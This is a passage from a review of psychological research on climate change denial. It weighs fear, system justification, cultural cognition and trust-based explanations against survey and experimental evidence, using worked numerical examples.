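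*Social and Ecological Dominance Orientations, Climate Change Denial, and Pro-Environmental Behaviour* (Kıral Uçar, Kaynak Malatyalı and Kaynak, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a smaller Turkish study, which gave the same denial questionnaire to 348 university students. Social dominance correlated with literal denial at 0.39 but with avoidance at only 0.16. The sample was not representative, and 72% of the students were women. Few denied the science. The average literal denial score was 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the correlation mostly reflects differences in how firmly the students accepted it.

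The Turkish results also leave it unclear how much avoidance matters. After Kıral Uçar and colleagues accounted for ideology, age, gender and the other forms of denial, only rationalization predicted how much the students had recently done for the environment, while avoidance, the response closest to fear, did not. An earlier German survey by Wullenkord and Reese also found that behaviour was directly linked to rationalization but not to avoidance, although people who avoided the subject were less motivated to protect the environment.

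Unmet needs are only an indirect measure of fear, since a contented person may still be terrified of climate change. The weak link with literal denial may therefore mean that fear matters little, or that unmet needs are a poor sign of who is afraid. In another survey in Wullenkord's thesis, unmet needs were associated with denial among men but not women, and people's needs in environmental matters predicted denial better than their needs in general. In an experiment with 392 Germans, she also tried to threaten the self-esteem of randomly chosen participants, but this did not change their level of denial. The result is only weak evidence against the fear explanation, because low self-esteem is different from dread of a catastrophe.

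### How worried conservatives cope

Politics may also affect how people respond to fear. Two American online studies, with 340 participants in 2020 and 274 in 2021, tested a version of this idea among people with at least some concern about climate change. Participants described a time when they had felt stressed about climate change, then said how often they used each of 14 ways of coping with such stress.

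The researchers grouped five of the strategies as disengagement: denial, giving up, self-blame, humour, and drinking or taking drugs. Conservatives who were more concerned used these strategies more. Among liberals, the relation was weak and could have been due to chance. In the 2020 study, a conservative with high concern scored about 0.5 points higher on the 1-to-4 disengagement scale than one with low concern. For liberals, the difference was about 0.2.

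The effect was smaller in 2021, when the researchers also asked how people usually coped with stress. Among conservatives with similar coping habits, the difference between high and low concern was only about 0.16 points, and among liberals there was none. Mah and Lickel (2022) report in a related conference poster, *Dispositional Coping Styles Predict Coping with Climate Change*, that people use their usual coping strategies when dealing with stress about the climate.

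These results suggest that worry leads to avoidance more readily among conservatives, perhaps because their friends and politicians offer them fewer ways to act on it. But worried people in both groups also made more plans, took more action and sought more support, and worry was more strongly related to these responses than to disengagement. Denial was among the least common strategies, and in the 2020 study it was the only one of the 14 that did not become more common as concern rose. The studies are therefore better evidence of how worried people avoid the subject than of why some people reject the science.

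The people in both samples already had some concern and were willing to answer questionnaires for a small payment. The samples left out the firmest sceptics, whose disbelief most needs explaining. If fear had caused some of those sceptics' disbelief, they might no longer have been concerned enough to take part.

### How denial can hide the fear behind it

The main weakness of surveys that compare anxiety with denial is that successful denial removes the fear that caused it. A survey that finds deniers are calm is therefore consistent with either fear or politics as the cause of their denial.

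An invented example shows how complete the problem can be. Suppose that a researcher surveys 1,000 people and gets these results:

| | Anxious | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny climate change | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Accept climate change | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Only 5% of the deniers are anxious, compared with 37.5% of the people who accept the science. The correlation between anxiety and denial is −0.28. At first glance, fear seems to have little to do with denial.

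Now suppose that everyone had believed the warning at first and that it had frightened 500 of them. Of these, 300 lived with the fear and went on believing. The other 200 could not bear it and persuaded themselves that the warning was false, which calmed all but 10 of them. The 500 people who were never frightened had no reason to deny the warning, so fear caused every case of denial. People's original fear would have had a correlation of +0.50 with later denial, but fear measured in the survey taken afterwards has a correlation of −0.28.

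The same table could arise even if fear caused none of the denial. Suppose that 200 people rejected the warning from the start because their party did, and that ten of them were anxious for reasons of their own. The other 800 accepted the warning, and 300 of them were anxious while 500 were not.

Measuring politics as well would not necessarily show whether fear caused the denial. Suppose that in the history where it did, 400 of the 1,000 people were conservatives and half of those conservatives were frightened. Suppose also that only conservatives could turn to denial, because only their party made disbelief respectable. All 200 deniers would then be conservatives. Politics would correlate with denial at 0.61 and anxiety at −0.28, so politics would appear to explain nearly all of the denial. In fact, denial required both fear and a party that rejected the warning, so neither the frightened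 liberals nor the calm conservatives denied anything.

Wullenkord acknowledges that, because she surveyed people only once, she cannot tell whether denial had numbed their anxiety or they had never been anxious. The same uncertainty applies to the calm sceptics whom Haltinner and colleagues surveyed in the American Northwest.

If anxious people count as evidence of fear and calm people count as evidence of hidden fear, no survey result could count against the fear explanation. To test it, researchers have to predict in advance who is likely to be frightened. One attempt used unmet needs, which barely predicted literal denial. Jylhä's measure of anxiety avoidance fits the theory more closely, and it did predict denial. Because there are few such tests and their results are mixed, hidden fear remains possible but has only modest support.

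### How far identity outweighs anxiety

In the surveys, politics and ideology predict literal denial much better than unmet needs, gender or education do. Deniers also report less climate anxiety than other people, so conscious dread is a poor description of what most of them feel. Fear may still have helped lead them to disbelieve. The strong correlation with ideology doesn't show that people were defending their group, since conservatives may simply hear different claims from the sources they trust.

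The same judgement applies to much of what Wullenkord calls interpretive denial, because the people who said climate change would not be severe were largely the same people who doubted it was real.

The results for literal denial cannot be applied to implicatory denial. In the 2016 meta-analysis, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.17 with private behaviour such as recycling and saving energy, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in that behaviour. Ideology still matters, and in Germany it predicted even avoidance better than unmet needs did. But avoidance is also the only response that anxious people report more often, and the one most closely related to unmet needs. The survey evidence for fear is therefore strongest as an explanation of why people avoid thinking about a danger they believe in, which is also what Norgaard inferred in Bygdaby.

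A stronger comparison would measure people's fear before they took a position on the warning and follow them for several years. Only six of the 93 European studies that Bourke and colleagues reviewed questioned people over time. The review excluded emotions, so none of the six was included to test fear.

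## System justification: defending the social order against bad news

System justification theory combines fear and ideology, which the surveys treat as competing predictors of denial, into a single process. In this account, bad news about their society makes people uneasy, and they relieve the unease by defending that society.

*System justification* is the tendency to see existing social and economic arrangements as fair and legitimate, and to defend them against threats. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory in 1994 to explain why people put up with social arrangements that disadvantage them. People depend on their country for work, schools and hospitals, and most cannot easily leave it. If they believe it is basically sound, they can feel certain about how life works, safe from disorder, and close to neighbours who share that belief.

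Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, describe how this belief is supposed to prevent stress by making society look stable and just, and to give people hope and a sense of control. People can also fall back on it when threatened, so a threat should strengthen it.

Climate change challenges the belief in two ways. Greenhouse gases come from ordinary economic activity, so accepting the science means accepting that the system does serious harm even when it works normally. Most remedies would also change the system. A person can avoid both conclusions by denying the problem, or by admitting it and trusting that things will work out. The theory could therefore explain literal denial and some implicatory denial.

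System justification does not depend on party loyalty. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* (Jacquet, Dietrich and Jost, 2014) distinguishes defending the system from defending oneself or one's group. A Republican who rejects climate science because other Republicans do is defending a group, whereas a Democrat who cannot believe, despite her party's position, that the government would let industry ruin the climate is defending the system.

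Jacquet and colleagues say that people with a stronger need to reduce uncertainty and threat are generally keener to preserve existing institutions. An event such as a recession may also make people more defensive for a while. The fear behind both responses includes the suspicion that one's society is unjust or cannot last, as well as dread of a hotter planet.

The theory also makes a prediction that the other explanations don't. If people came to see environmental action as a way to preserve their society, that society's strongest defenders should drop their resistance, even though the danger would be just as great and their party's position would be the same.

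### The 2010 studies

Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith tested these ideas in *System justification, the denial of global warming, and the possibility of "system-sanctioned change"* (2010). On the scale they used, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness."

In the first two studies by Feygina and colleagues, people who scored higher on system justification denied environmental problems more. In the second, they also did less for the environment. The researchers then used mediation analysis to examine why conservatives, men and people who identified strongly with their country were more inclined to deny these problems. According to *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, the team's article for the Association for Psychological Science, conservatives and men were more likely to think American society fair and legitimate, which accounted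 for at least part of their greater denial. The research paper gives the same explanation for national identification.

The third study was an experiment with 41 students at New York University, 30 of them women. All read a passage about how much a person's well-being depends on the country they live in, which affects their taxes, job and even chances of a happy marriage. They also read two bland sentences about research on the environment. One group then read two more sentences, saying that being pro-environmental protects the American way of life and that conserving the country's resources is patriotic.

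The students rated ten statements about what they intended to do for the environment, on a scale from 1 to 9. The question was whether the patriotic sentences changed the relation between system justification and these intentions. Researchers test this with an *interaction*, an extra term in the equation that predicts the outcome:

intention = constant + *b*₁ × justification + *b*₂ × message + *b*₃ × justification × message

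Here "message" is 1 for students who read the patriotic sentences and 0 for the others. Without the sentences, the slope for system justification is *b*₁ = −0.46, so each extra point of system justification went with intentions almost half a point lower. With the sentences, the slope is *b*₁ + *b*₃ = −0.46 + 0.95 = 0.49, so the negative relation disappeared. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time.

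The experimenters then pretended that the study was over and showed the students seven environmental petitions, supposedly from a campus group. The students had no reason to connect the petitions with what they had read, but the same interaction appeared in their responses.

The results for particular kinds of student were much weaker. The patriotic sentences raised intentions by 1.40 points among defenders of the system, meaning students one standard deviation above the average on system justification, and lowered them by 1.00 point among critics, who were one standard deviation below it. Feygina and colleagues treated the first effect as real and the second as no effect, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a sample of 41, only six or seven students would normally score that far above the average, so the experiment provides little evidence about committed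 defenders of the system.

### A larger replication

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment online in August 2022 with 567 American adults, after publicly registering their analysis plan. They kept the original passages and questions, updated the petitions, and added a third group that read nothing. The table compares the results for intentions.

| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two original groups | 41 | 378 |
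| Slope without the patriotic sentences | −0.46 | 0.05 |
| Slope with the patriotic sentences | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Chance of so large an interaction if none existed | 3% | 67% |
| Slope for people who read nothing | not tested | −0.24 |

The patriotic sentences made no detectable difference to the slope because there was no negative relation between system justification and intentions for them to remove. That relation did appear among people who had read nothing. The passage about depending on one's country, which both original groups read, seems to have flattened the slope. People low in system justification had average intentions of 4.97 if they read nothing and 4.30 if they read both the passage and the patriotic sentences. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how much the system controls may discourage people who would otherwise try to change it.

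The petitions came closer to the 2010 result. These are the estimated shares of people who agreed to sign at least four of the seven:

| What people read | Low in system justification | High in system justification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 40% |
| The passage on dependence | 61% | 35% |
| The passage and the patriotic sentences | 48% | 50% |

The patriotic sentences removed the gap between defenders and critics of the system, but about half of the change came from critics signing less. All three groups signed between 3.2 and 3.3 petitions on average. When Kim and colleagues analysed the exact number signed, the gain over the original control group was clear only among people who scored above 7.48 on the nine-point scale. If scores followed a bell curve, that would be about one person in a hundred.

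Participants in the replication, unlike those in the original experiment, answered the survey at home and could have guessed that the petitions were part of it. They also leaned liberal, and neither study included many strong defenders of the system, so the message may still work on such people. But the 2010 experiment had even fewer of them, so it cannot support a claim about them that the larger replication does not.

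### The patriotic message in the United States and abroad

Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) reported a much larger test in *Effects of system-sanctioned framing on climate awareness and environmental action*, using a nationally representative American sample and data from 63 countries. In the United States, a patriotic message increased both liberals' and conservatives' belief in climate change, support for environmental policies and willingness to share climate information on social media.

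The size of the effect is less certain. Reynolds (2024), in *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*, gives increases of 18% for belief, 12% for policy support and 13% for sharing in the United States, and 7%, 3% and 14% across all 63 countries. Kim and colleagues cite much smaller effects for the same message across those countries: 0.85%, 0.74% and 5.81%. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations. Mason and colleagues call the international effects small, which fits the lower figures better. An 18% rise in belief would also be remarkably large for a message that takes a few minutes to read.

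*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) also analyzes the international data. In the control group, belief in climate change averaged 80.7 out of 100 among the more liberal people in each country and 74.2 among the more conservative. An increase of less than one point would leave most of that 6.5-point gap in place, even if only conservatives responded.

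Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that the message raised belief among both liberals and conservatives. It clearly raised policy support only among liberals, although the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Participants could also do tedious work on a screen to have real trees planted, and conservatives who had read the message planted fewer trees than conservatives in the control group. Most of the other messages in the trial had the same effect on conservatives, perhaps because people who had spent longer reading were less willing to spend time on the tree task.

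So the 2010 result held only in part. A patriotic message can raise belief in climate change, at least in the United States. But in the original finding, the message worked on people who defend the system, which closed the gap between them and everyone else. A message that moves liberals and conservatives equally leaves the gap unchanged. It might work simply because people like to hear their country praised, or because they learn something from it.

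The wording makes the second possibility quite likely. According to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, the main report of the trial, participants given the American version first read that floods put a quarter of Americans at risk of losing their homes and that wildfires threaten millions, then read the patriotic appeal. The comparison group read an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations*, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of patriotism from the effect of news about local damage. The students in 2010 read nothing about damage.

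Mason and colleagues see the American results as support for the theory. According to Reynolds, they suggest that Americans of every political leaning are relatively distrustful about climate change, so liberals' views can shift too. They also point out that American politicians often present the economy and the environment as incompatible, so a message that reconciles them may be welcome to anyone. Their reading is reasonable, since the theory holds that liberals also have some need to believe in their society. But it makes the theory harder to test, because the message would count as a success whether or not conservatives responded more than liberals.

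The message was moderately successful in Brazil, France and Israel but backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia. Testing three outcomes in each of 63 countries gives 189 comparisons, and about nine of them would look significant by chance alone, so these national differences need to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on them. Differences between parties within one country can also mislead. In *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ten studies that had reported such differences and found that many did not hold up after accounting for other ways in which the partisans differed. For example, a message may seem to work on Republicans because of their party when it works on them because of their age.

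### Opinion, motive and the order of causes

The scale records people's opinions, so it can't show whether they hold them because of the motive the theory proposes. Someone may agree that "In general, the American political system operates as it should" because they need to believe it, or because what they have seen suggests it is true. The average score in the replication was 3.77 out of 9, so respondents on average mildly disagreed with the statements. Those whom Kim and colleagues counted as high in system justification scored about 5.4, barely above the midpoint. They also cite a study of 19 nations in which only China had an average above the midpoint. These low scores fit poorly with the idea that people have a widespread need to believe society is fair.

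The scale also overlaps with conservatism. A second version, about the economy, includes the statement "If people work hard, they almost always get what they want," which could easily appear in a questionnaire on conservative economic views. When scores on this version predict doubt about climate change, they may largely reflect the link between free-market ideology and disbelief that Hornsey and colleagues found.

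This weakens the mediation result too. If the scale partly measures conservatism, using it to explain why conservatives deny environmental problems is partly circular. But the overlap is incomplete. In the replication, the response to the patriotic sentences depended on system justification but not on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. And in Wullenkord's German survey, system justification barely correlated with the measures of right-wing ideology. That weak correlation is evidence that the two are distinct, but it fits poorly with the theory's prediction that people on the right defend the system more.

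The mediation result also assumes that conservatism causes faith in the system, which in turn causes denial. But a person who already doubts climate change has one less reason to think the economy is harmful, so they may rate society as fairer.

### Whether threat strengthens the defence

The theorists answer this objection with experiments. In one described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants read a newspaper article about climate change. Some were then told that the political system strongly affected their lives, and others that its effect was weak. The first group later remembered the human share of carbon emissions as smaller than the article had said. They also tended to remember scientists who had found errors in a climate report as sceptics, although those scientists accepted human-caused warming. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so earlier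 doubts about climate change cannot easily explain the difference.

In another study, researchers stopped people in Washington Square Park in New York in summer and asked them to estimate the temperature. People who scored high on system justification gave lower estimates, and so did people the researchers had made to feel dependent on the system. The result is striking, but it should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

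Both experiments used a sense of dependence, which is different from fear because a person can feel dependent on a country without feeling that anything threatens it. An experiment by Hennes and colleagues in 2016 came closer to testing fear by telling some participants about an American recession. Kim and colleagues report that system justification had no overall effect on memory in that group. People who were normally critical of the system remembered the climate information less well, much as the system's defenders did, while the news had no detectable effect on the defenders. This fits the idea that a threat can make almost anyone defensive, but people's scores on system justification stayed the same, so if the motive grew stronger, the scale did not detect it.

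A review by Sotola and Credé, cited by Kim and colleagues, estimated from the studies' low statistical power that only 14% of main effects and 19% of interactions in experiments on system justification would replicate. For experiments using the dependence passage, the estimate was 67%. The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim that reminding people of their dependence makes them more protective of the system, and much weaker for the patriotic remedy.

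Jacquet and colleagues describe a suggestive survey of Finnish students. Those who saw climate change as a threat to the national system justified that system more, and those who justified it more were more likely to deny that humans cause climate change. This fits the sequence the theory predicts and suggests how fear could coexist with denial, since a student can be alarmed by a changing climate and still refuse to blame the Finnish way of life for it. But the students answered all the questions at one time, so the order is again an assumption.

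If defending the system soothes people, its defenders should be calmer about the climate. In national surveys in Australia, people who justified the economic system reported less negative feeling about climate change. But like the calm sceptics in the American Northwest, they may simply have felt less upset because they thought the problem was exaggerated. Jylhä found that people who try to avoid anxiety also score higher on system justification, but Wullenkord and her colleagues found no link between system justification and climate anxiety in Germany.

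The idea that dread of climate catastrophe leads people to defend the system is still largely an inference. Jacquet and colleagues argue that frightening messages increase people's wish for firm answers and their liking for conservative labels and policies, and warn that such messages may provoke denial. They also acknowledge that few studies had isolated what causes the link between ideology and environmental views. To test the idea directly, researchers could frighten randomly chosen people about the climate, then measure their faith in the system and their belief in the science.

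## Cultural cognition: group values and the effect of knowledge

Someone with no wish to defend the social order may still reject a warning because their friends and coworkers reject it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues developed a theory of *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about disputed risks that fit the values of one's group. If they are right, teaching people more science will not settle the argument over climate change, and the people who reason best may disagree about it the most.

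### Why fitting in can be rational

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) makes the argument with two imaginary people. One works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City, where his colleagues might shun him if he said climate change worried him. The other is an English professor in Boston, who would fare about as badly if she called the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither one's beliefs can change the climate, because a single shopper or voter has too little effect. But both depend on the people around them for company and support, so each is better off sharing their colleagues' opinion, whether or not it is true.

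The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Holding an accurate but unpopular belief pays only if

*p* × *V* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that one person's belief changes what happens to the climate, *V* is what that change would be worth to the person, and *S* is the cost of losing standing in the group. Suppose that *V* is $1 million and *p* is one in 100 million. The left side is then worth one cent, and almost any awkwardness at lunch costs more than that.

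Kahan and colleagues argue that motivated reasoning leads people to their group's opinion without their noticing or calculating whether it benefits them. The habit happens to serve them well, but it is bad for the country, because citizens who all reason this way may never agree about a danger they share.

The argument has two weak points. First, the calculation includes only what the refinery worker stands to gain. If he also cared about 300 million other people, and put the harm to each of them at just $1,000, *V* would be $300 billion and the left side would be $3,000. Second, his colleagues can react only to what he says, so he could believe that climate change is serious and keep quiet, as people in Bygdaby did. The argument therefore explains silence and public denial more easily than private disbelief, unless people find it hard to think one thing and say another.

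### How the researchers score group values

The theory needs a measure of values that doesn't mention the climate, so Kahan and his colleagues use two scales. One runs from hierarchy to equality and concerns whether authority should follow fixed social ranks, such as those based on gender, race and class. The other runs from individualism to community and concerns whether people should look after themselves without interference, or society should look after them and may limit their choices to do so.

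Each scale has six statements, and people choose one of six levels of agreement for each. Someone who agrees that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" scores higher on hierarchy, while someone who wants wealth shared more equally scores lower. People who agree that "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives" score higher on individualism.

People in the top half of both scales are *hierarchical individualists*, and people in the bottom half of both are *egalitarian communitarians*. The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will doubt environmental dangers, because acknowledging them would justify restricting the commerce and industry they value. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they are inclined to believe that these also do physical harm.

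These groups only partly match the two American parties. In the 2012 study, the typical hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the typical egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the gap between them over climate change was larger than the gap that party and ideology alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

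However, the scales' twelve statements do not cover what a person's friends believe or what the person would lose by disagreeing with them, which matters most in the refinery story. A hermit who hated regulation would score as a strong individualist and would have the same reason to dislike climate science, even though he had no group to please. When these scores predict doubt, they show that values matter, but it is a further inference that people are protecting their place in a group.

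### The survey of knowledge and concern

Kahan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults in January 2010. People rated how much risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 ("no risk") to 10 ("extreme risk"). The average rating was 5.7. They also answered eight questions about basic science and 14 about numbers and probability. 68% correctly answered that antibiotics do not kill viruses. Only 12% solved a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of 10, so the puzzle tests whether they check their first impression.

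The study tested a common explanation for public doubt, that people know too little science and rely too much on gut feeling. If that is right, concern should rise with test scores, and the gap between the value groups should shrink, because people who can judge the evidence for themselves have less need to copy their friends.

Concern about climate change fell very slightly as test scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4, although the hierarchical individualists did slightly better on both tests.

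To see whether knowledge changed the gap, the researchers fitted an equation with interaction terms, like the one in the patriotic message experiment:

concern = −0.04*K* − 0.46*H* − 0.30*I* − 0.05*HK* − 0.02*IK*

Here *K* is the combined test score, *H* is hierarchy and *I* is individualism, all measured as distances from the average. The table converts the formula's predictions into points on the risk scale. It compares people one standard deviation above average on both value scales with people one standard deviation below average on both, treating a standard deviation as one unit on each scale.

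| Combined test score | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Average | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| High | 2.7 | 8.4 |

The gap is about one point wider among high scorers than among low scorers. Most of that difference comes from the hierarchical individualists, whose concern falls as their scores rise.

The common summary, "the most capable people were the most divided", is accurate but can mislead. People with low scores were already almost five points apart. Adding the two interaction terms to the equation raised the share of variation it explained only from 30% to 31%. If knowledge made no real difference to the gap, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 4.5% of the time, just under the usual 5% cutoff.

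The values themselves accounted for nearly all of that 30%, compared with 7% or 8% for each scale in the 2016 meta-analysis by Hornsey and colleagues. The difference may partly be because the survey covered only Americans and asked how serious the risk was rather than whether climate change was real.

The safest conclusion from the survey is that a shortage of scientific knowledge cannot explain why these groups disagreed, because the disagreement was at least as large among people who knew a lot of science. The claim that knowledge makes the disagreement worse rests on a much smaller effect. Jacquet and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, in which people who felt they understood climate change well were more polarized. But people with strong opinions tend to think they are well informed, so the polls add only a little support for that claim.

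The survey also asked about nuclear power, and there too the gap between the value groups widened as test scores rose. Kahan and colleagues present this as further support for the theory, but the details fit it less well. Their equation implies that better-informed people in both groups were less worried about nuclear power, and that the gap grew because concern fell about twice as fast among hierarchical individualists. If egalitarian communitarians had been using their knowledge to defend their group's view, the best informed of them should have been at least as worried as the rest, but they were less worried and so closer to the other group's position.

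Test scores weren't randomly assigned, either. People who do well on such tests may also read more news and follow politics more closely, and so know better what their own side says. Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and ask for experiments to check it.

The results are weak evidence against fear as a cause of disbelief. If understanding the danger better led people to deny it, better-informed people should have been less concerned whatever their values, but among egalitarian communitarians, the better informed were slightly more concerned.

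### What people know and what they say they believe

Three years later, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan questioned whether surveys measure belief properly. His main example was evolution. About 45% of Americans tell pollsters that humans did not evolve from another species, and commentators usually blame bad science teaching. But people who say they believe in evolution answer questions about natural selection or random mutation no better than people who say they don't.

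Kahan gave about 2,000 people an 18-question test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, which included a true-or-false statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average score on the test, those who were not very religious had about an 80% chance of marking the statement true, and religious people had about a 30% chance. Religious people who did better on the rest of the test were no more likely to mark the statement true. Those in the top 1% had only about a 23% chance of doing so, even though they would probably solve a probability problem that almost everyone else gets wrong.

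The gap disappeared when the statement began "According to the theory of evolution". Religious people knew what the theory said about as well as anyone else, and they could now report it without saying they believed it.

Kahan argues that the same is true of climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an “Ordinary climate science intelligence” assessment* explains that he wrote a separate test of climate knowledge because asking people whether they "believe in" human-caused climate change does not measure what they know about the evidence. Kahan concludes from the results that Americans with different values disagree very little about what science knows. In later data, the Project found that believers and disbelievers differed on the test, but by much less than one would expect if knowledge explained their beliefs.

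Kahan argues that people use reason both to find out what is known and to be the kind of person their community respects, and that a question about belief in climate change prompts the second use. *Science Denial* similarly allows that people may reject a scientific claim to show political support, caring little whether the claim is true. If many people answer pollsters for this reason, surveys overstate how much literal denial there is.

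But distrust is a simpler explanation for these results. A person can describe astrology accurately without believing it. Similarly, the religious people in Kahan's sample may have understood the theory of evolution and sincerely thought it false, and a conservative may know exactly what climate scientists say and not trust them. Distrust would lead to a gap between knowing the science and believing it, whether or not group loyalty played a part.

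### How trust alone can push people apart

The disagreement between the value groups might therefore come from trust, with no wish to belong behind it. A short calculation shows how. When people hear a message, Bayes' rule says that they should revise the odds they give to a claim as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

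Suppose Ellen and Ray both start out thinking there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that humans are warming the planet. Climate scientists say humans are responsible, and a think tank says they are not.

Ellen thinks there is a 90% chance that scientists would say this if it were true and a 30% chance that they would say it if it were false. Their statement therefore triples her odds that it is true. She thinks the think tank would deny it whatever the facts were, so its denial leaves her odds unchanged.

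Ray, by contrast, thinks scientists would blame humans whether or not the claim were true, because their grants depend on it. But he gives the think tank a 90% chance of denying the claim if it were false and only a 30% chance if it were true, so its denial divides his odds by 3. Although Ellen and Ray began with the same belief, heard the same two statements and wanted only to be right, she ends at 75% and he ends at 25%.

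Now suppose that they read more, and hear further statements from each side that they judge in the same way:

| Statements heard from each side | Ellen's belief | Ray's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 75% | 25% |
| Two | 90% | 10% |
| Three | 96% | 4% |

The people who have heard the most disagree the most, as Kahan and colleagues found in their survey. In the table, this happens because people learn more from the sources they trust, even though nobody is defending a group.

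The table assumes that each new statement is independent evidence. If three think tanks repeat one another, Ray should count them once. Counting repetition as new support is a common mistake, and people can make it without a motive to reach a particular conclusion.

People can also read the same words as stronger or weaker evidence. Jacquet and colleagues describe a study that asked 556 Americans to interpret a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. Readers on average took it to mean 62%, and conservatives about 50%. The conservatives may have been protecting their politics or discounting a source they thought was prone to exaggerate.

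### What a consensus says about the scientists

The two explanations also make different predictions about what happens when people learn that nearly all climate scientists agree. In 2011 Kahan and two colleagues applied cultural cognition to scientific consensus. Van der Linden (2017) writes in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that their thesis predicts publicizing the consensus will only divide people further, because they attend selectively to evidence that suits their group, but that this mostly hasn't happened in studies of consensus messages. He was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, so his summary is not neutral, but a later experiment by another team is consistent with it.

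Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, surveyed 2,545 Americans, asking them to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, people rated their own belief in human-caused climate change from 0 to 100. They also rated how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side were.

In the control group of 847 people, belief rose by 0.24 points for each percentage point of agreement among scientists, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. Republicans started with less belief than Democrats and thought better of the dissenting scientists, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the parties in how much agreement raised belief. If Republicans had been defending their group's position, one would expect agreement to raise their belief less. The levels of agreement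 were hypothetical, though, and people may concede a point more easily when the survey is imaginary.

As agreement rose, people also rated the scientists on both sides as more skilled and more biased. Orchinik and colleagues point out that both inferences make sense. A field can reach near-total agreement because its members are good at finding the truth, or because they are all biased in the same direction.

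This means that stronger agreement among scientists can reasonably lower someone's belief in human-caused warming. Suppose Joan sees a 60% chance that humans are warming the planet and the scientists are honest, and a 40% chance that humans are not and the scientists are colluding. She thinks honest scientists always argue about something, so they would reach 90% agreement half the time but 99% only a tenth of the time. For colluding scientists, she reverses those figures. If Joan hears that 90% of scientists agree, her belief in human-caused warming rises from 60% to 88%. If she hears that 99% agree, it falls to 23%. Someone who started with only a 1% chance of collusion would still be 95% sure of human-caused warming after hearing the 99% figure.

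About a quarter of the control group did believe less, on average, as agreement rose. The share was 54% when agreement went from 97% to 99%, but roughly half would be expected to go down if such a small step had no effect and people's answers varied slightly at random.

Orchinik and colleagues estimate that 45% of the effect of consensus on belief ran through people's opinions of the scientists, mainly of how skilled they were. In two further experiments, the estimates were 40% and 9%, so the size of this share is very uncertain. This part of the analysis is also correlational, so people may come to believe in climate change first and then rate the scientists who warned of it as more skilled.

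A randomized part of the study avoids that problem. Some participants first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science, which made no claim about whether humans were changing the climate. Their belief was 2.4 points higher than the control group's at the same levels of agreement, and they considered the scientists in the majority more skilled. A second paragraph, about how institutions limit bias among scientists, had a less certain effect on belief. So trust can affect belief, but the effect was small compared with the difference between the parties.

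### Separating the wish to belong from trust

Ray may trust the think tank because he checked its earlier claims and found them sound, or because it is on his side. In the second case, the wish to belong still affected his belief, but at an earlier stage, by influencing whom he trusts. *Science Denial* notes that people are more inclined to believe a message, or at least to voice support for it, when it comes from someone they identify with and consider reliable. In ordinary life, people largely identify with the same people they consider reliable.

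The media people use can also shape their trust. Jacquet and colleagues report that researchers surveyed 2,497 Americans in 2008 and 1,036 of them again in 2011. The more people used conservative media, the less certain they were that climate change was real and the less they trusted science over time. They might have learned distrust from what they watched, without trying to please anyone, though they had also chosen what to watch.

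A better test makes people's group identity more prominent without changing the information they have. If trust explains people's beliefs, a reminder of their politics should have no effect, because it adds no information about the climate. Jacquet and colleagues describe an Australian experiment of this kind, in which making people's political identity more prominent led those on the right to express more scepticism. This is better evidence for the role of identity than any of the survey results. Even so, the reminder may have brought to mind arguments that people had heard from their party and believed, or it may have changed what they were willing to say without changing their private opinion.

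In another experiment from the same review, participants received $2 to spend on a light bulb, and all of them learned that the compact fluorescent bulb would save money and last longer. When it cost three times as much as the ordinary bulb, conservatives and moderates were less likely to choose it with a label calling it good for the environment than without one. Some buyers may have avoided the labeled bulb so as not to look like environmentalists, while others may have suspected that a "green" bulb would be dimmer. A person can also dislike the image of environmentalism without doubting that the planet is warming.

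Paying people for correct answers would help to distinguish those who sincerely doubt climate change from those who deny it only to show which side they are on. The second group should change their answers if the payment is large enough, while people who distrust the scientists should keep giving the same ones. But payment would not reveal why the sincere disbelievers distrust the scientists.

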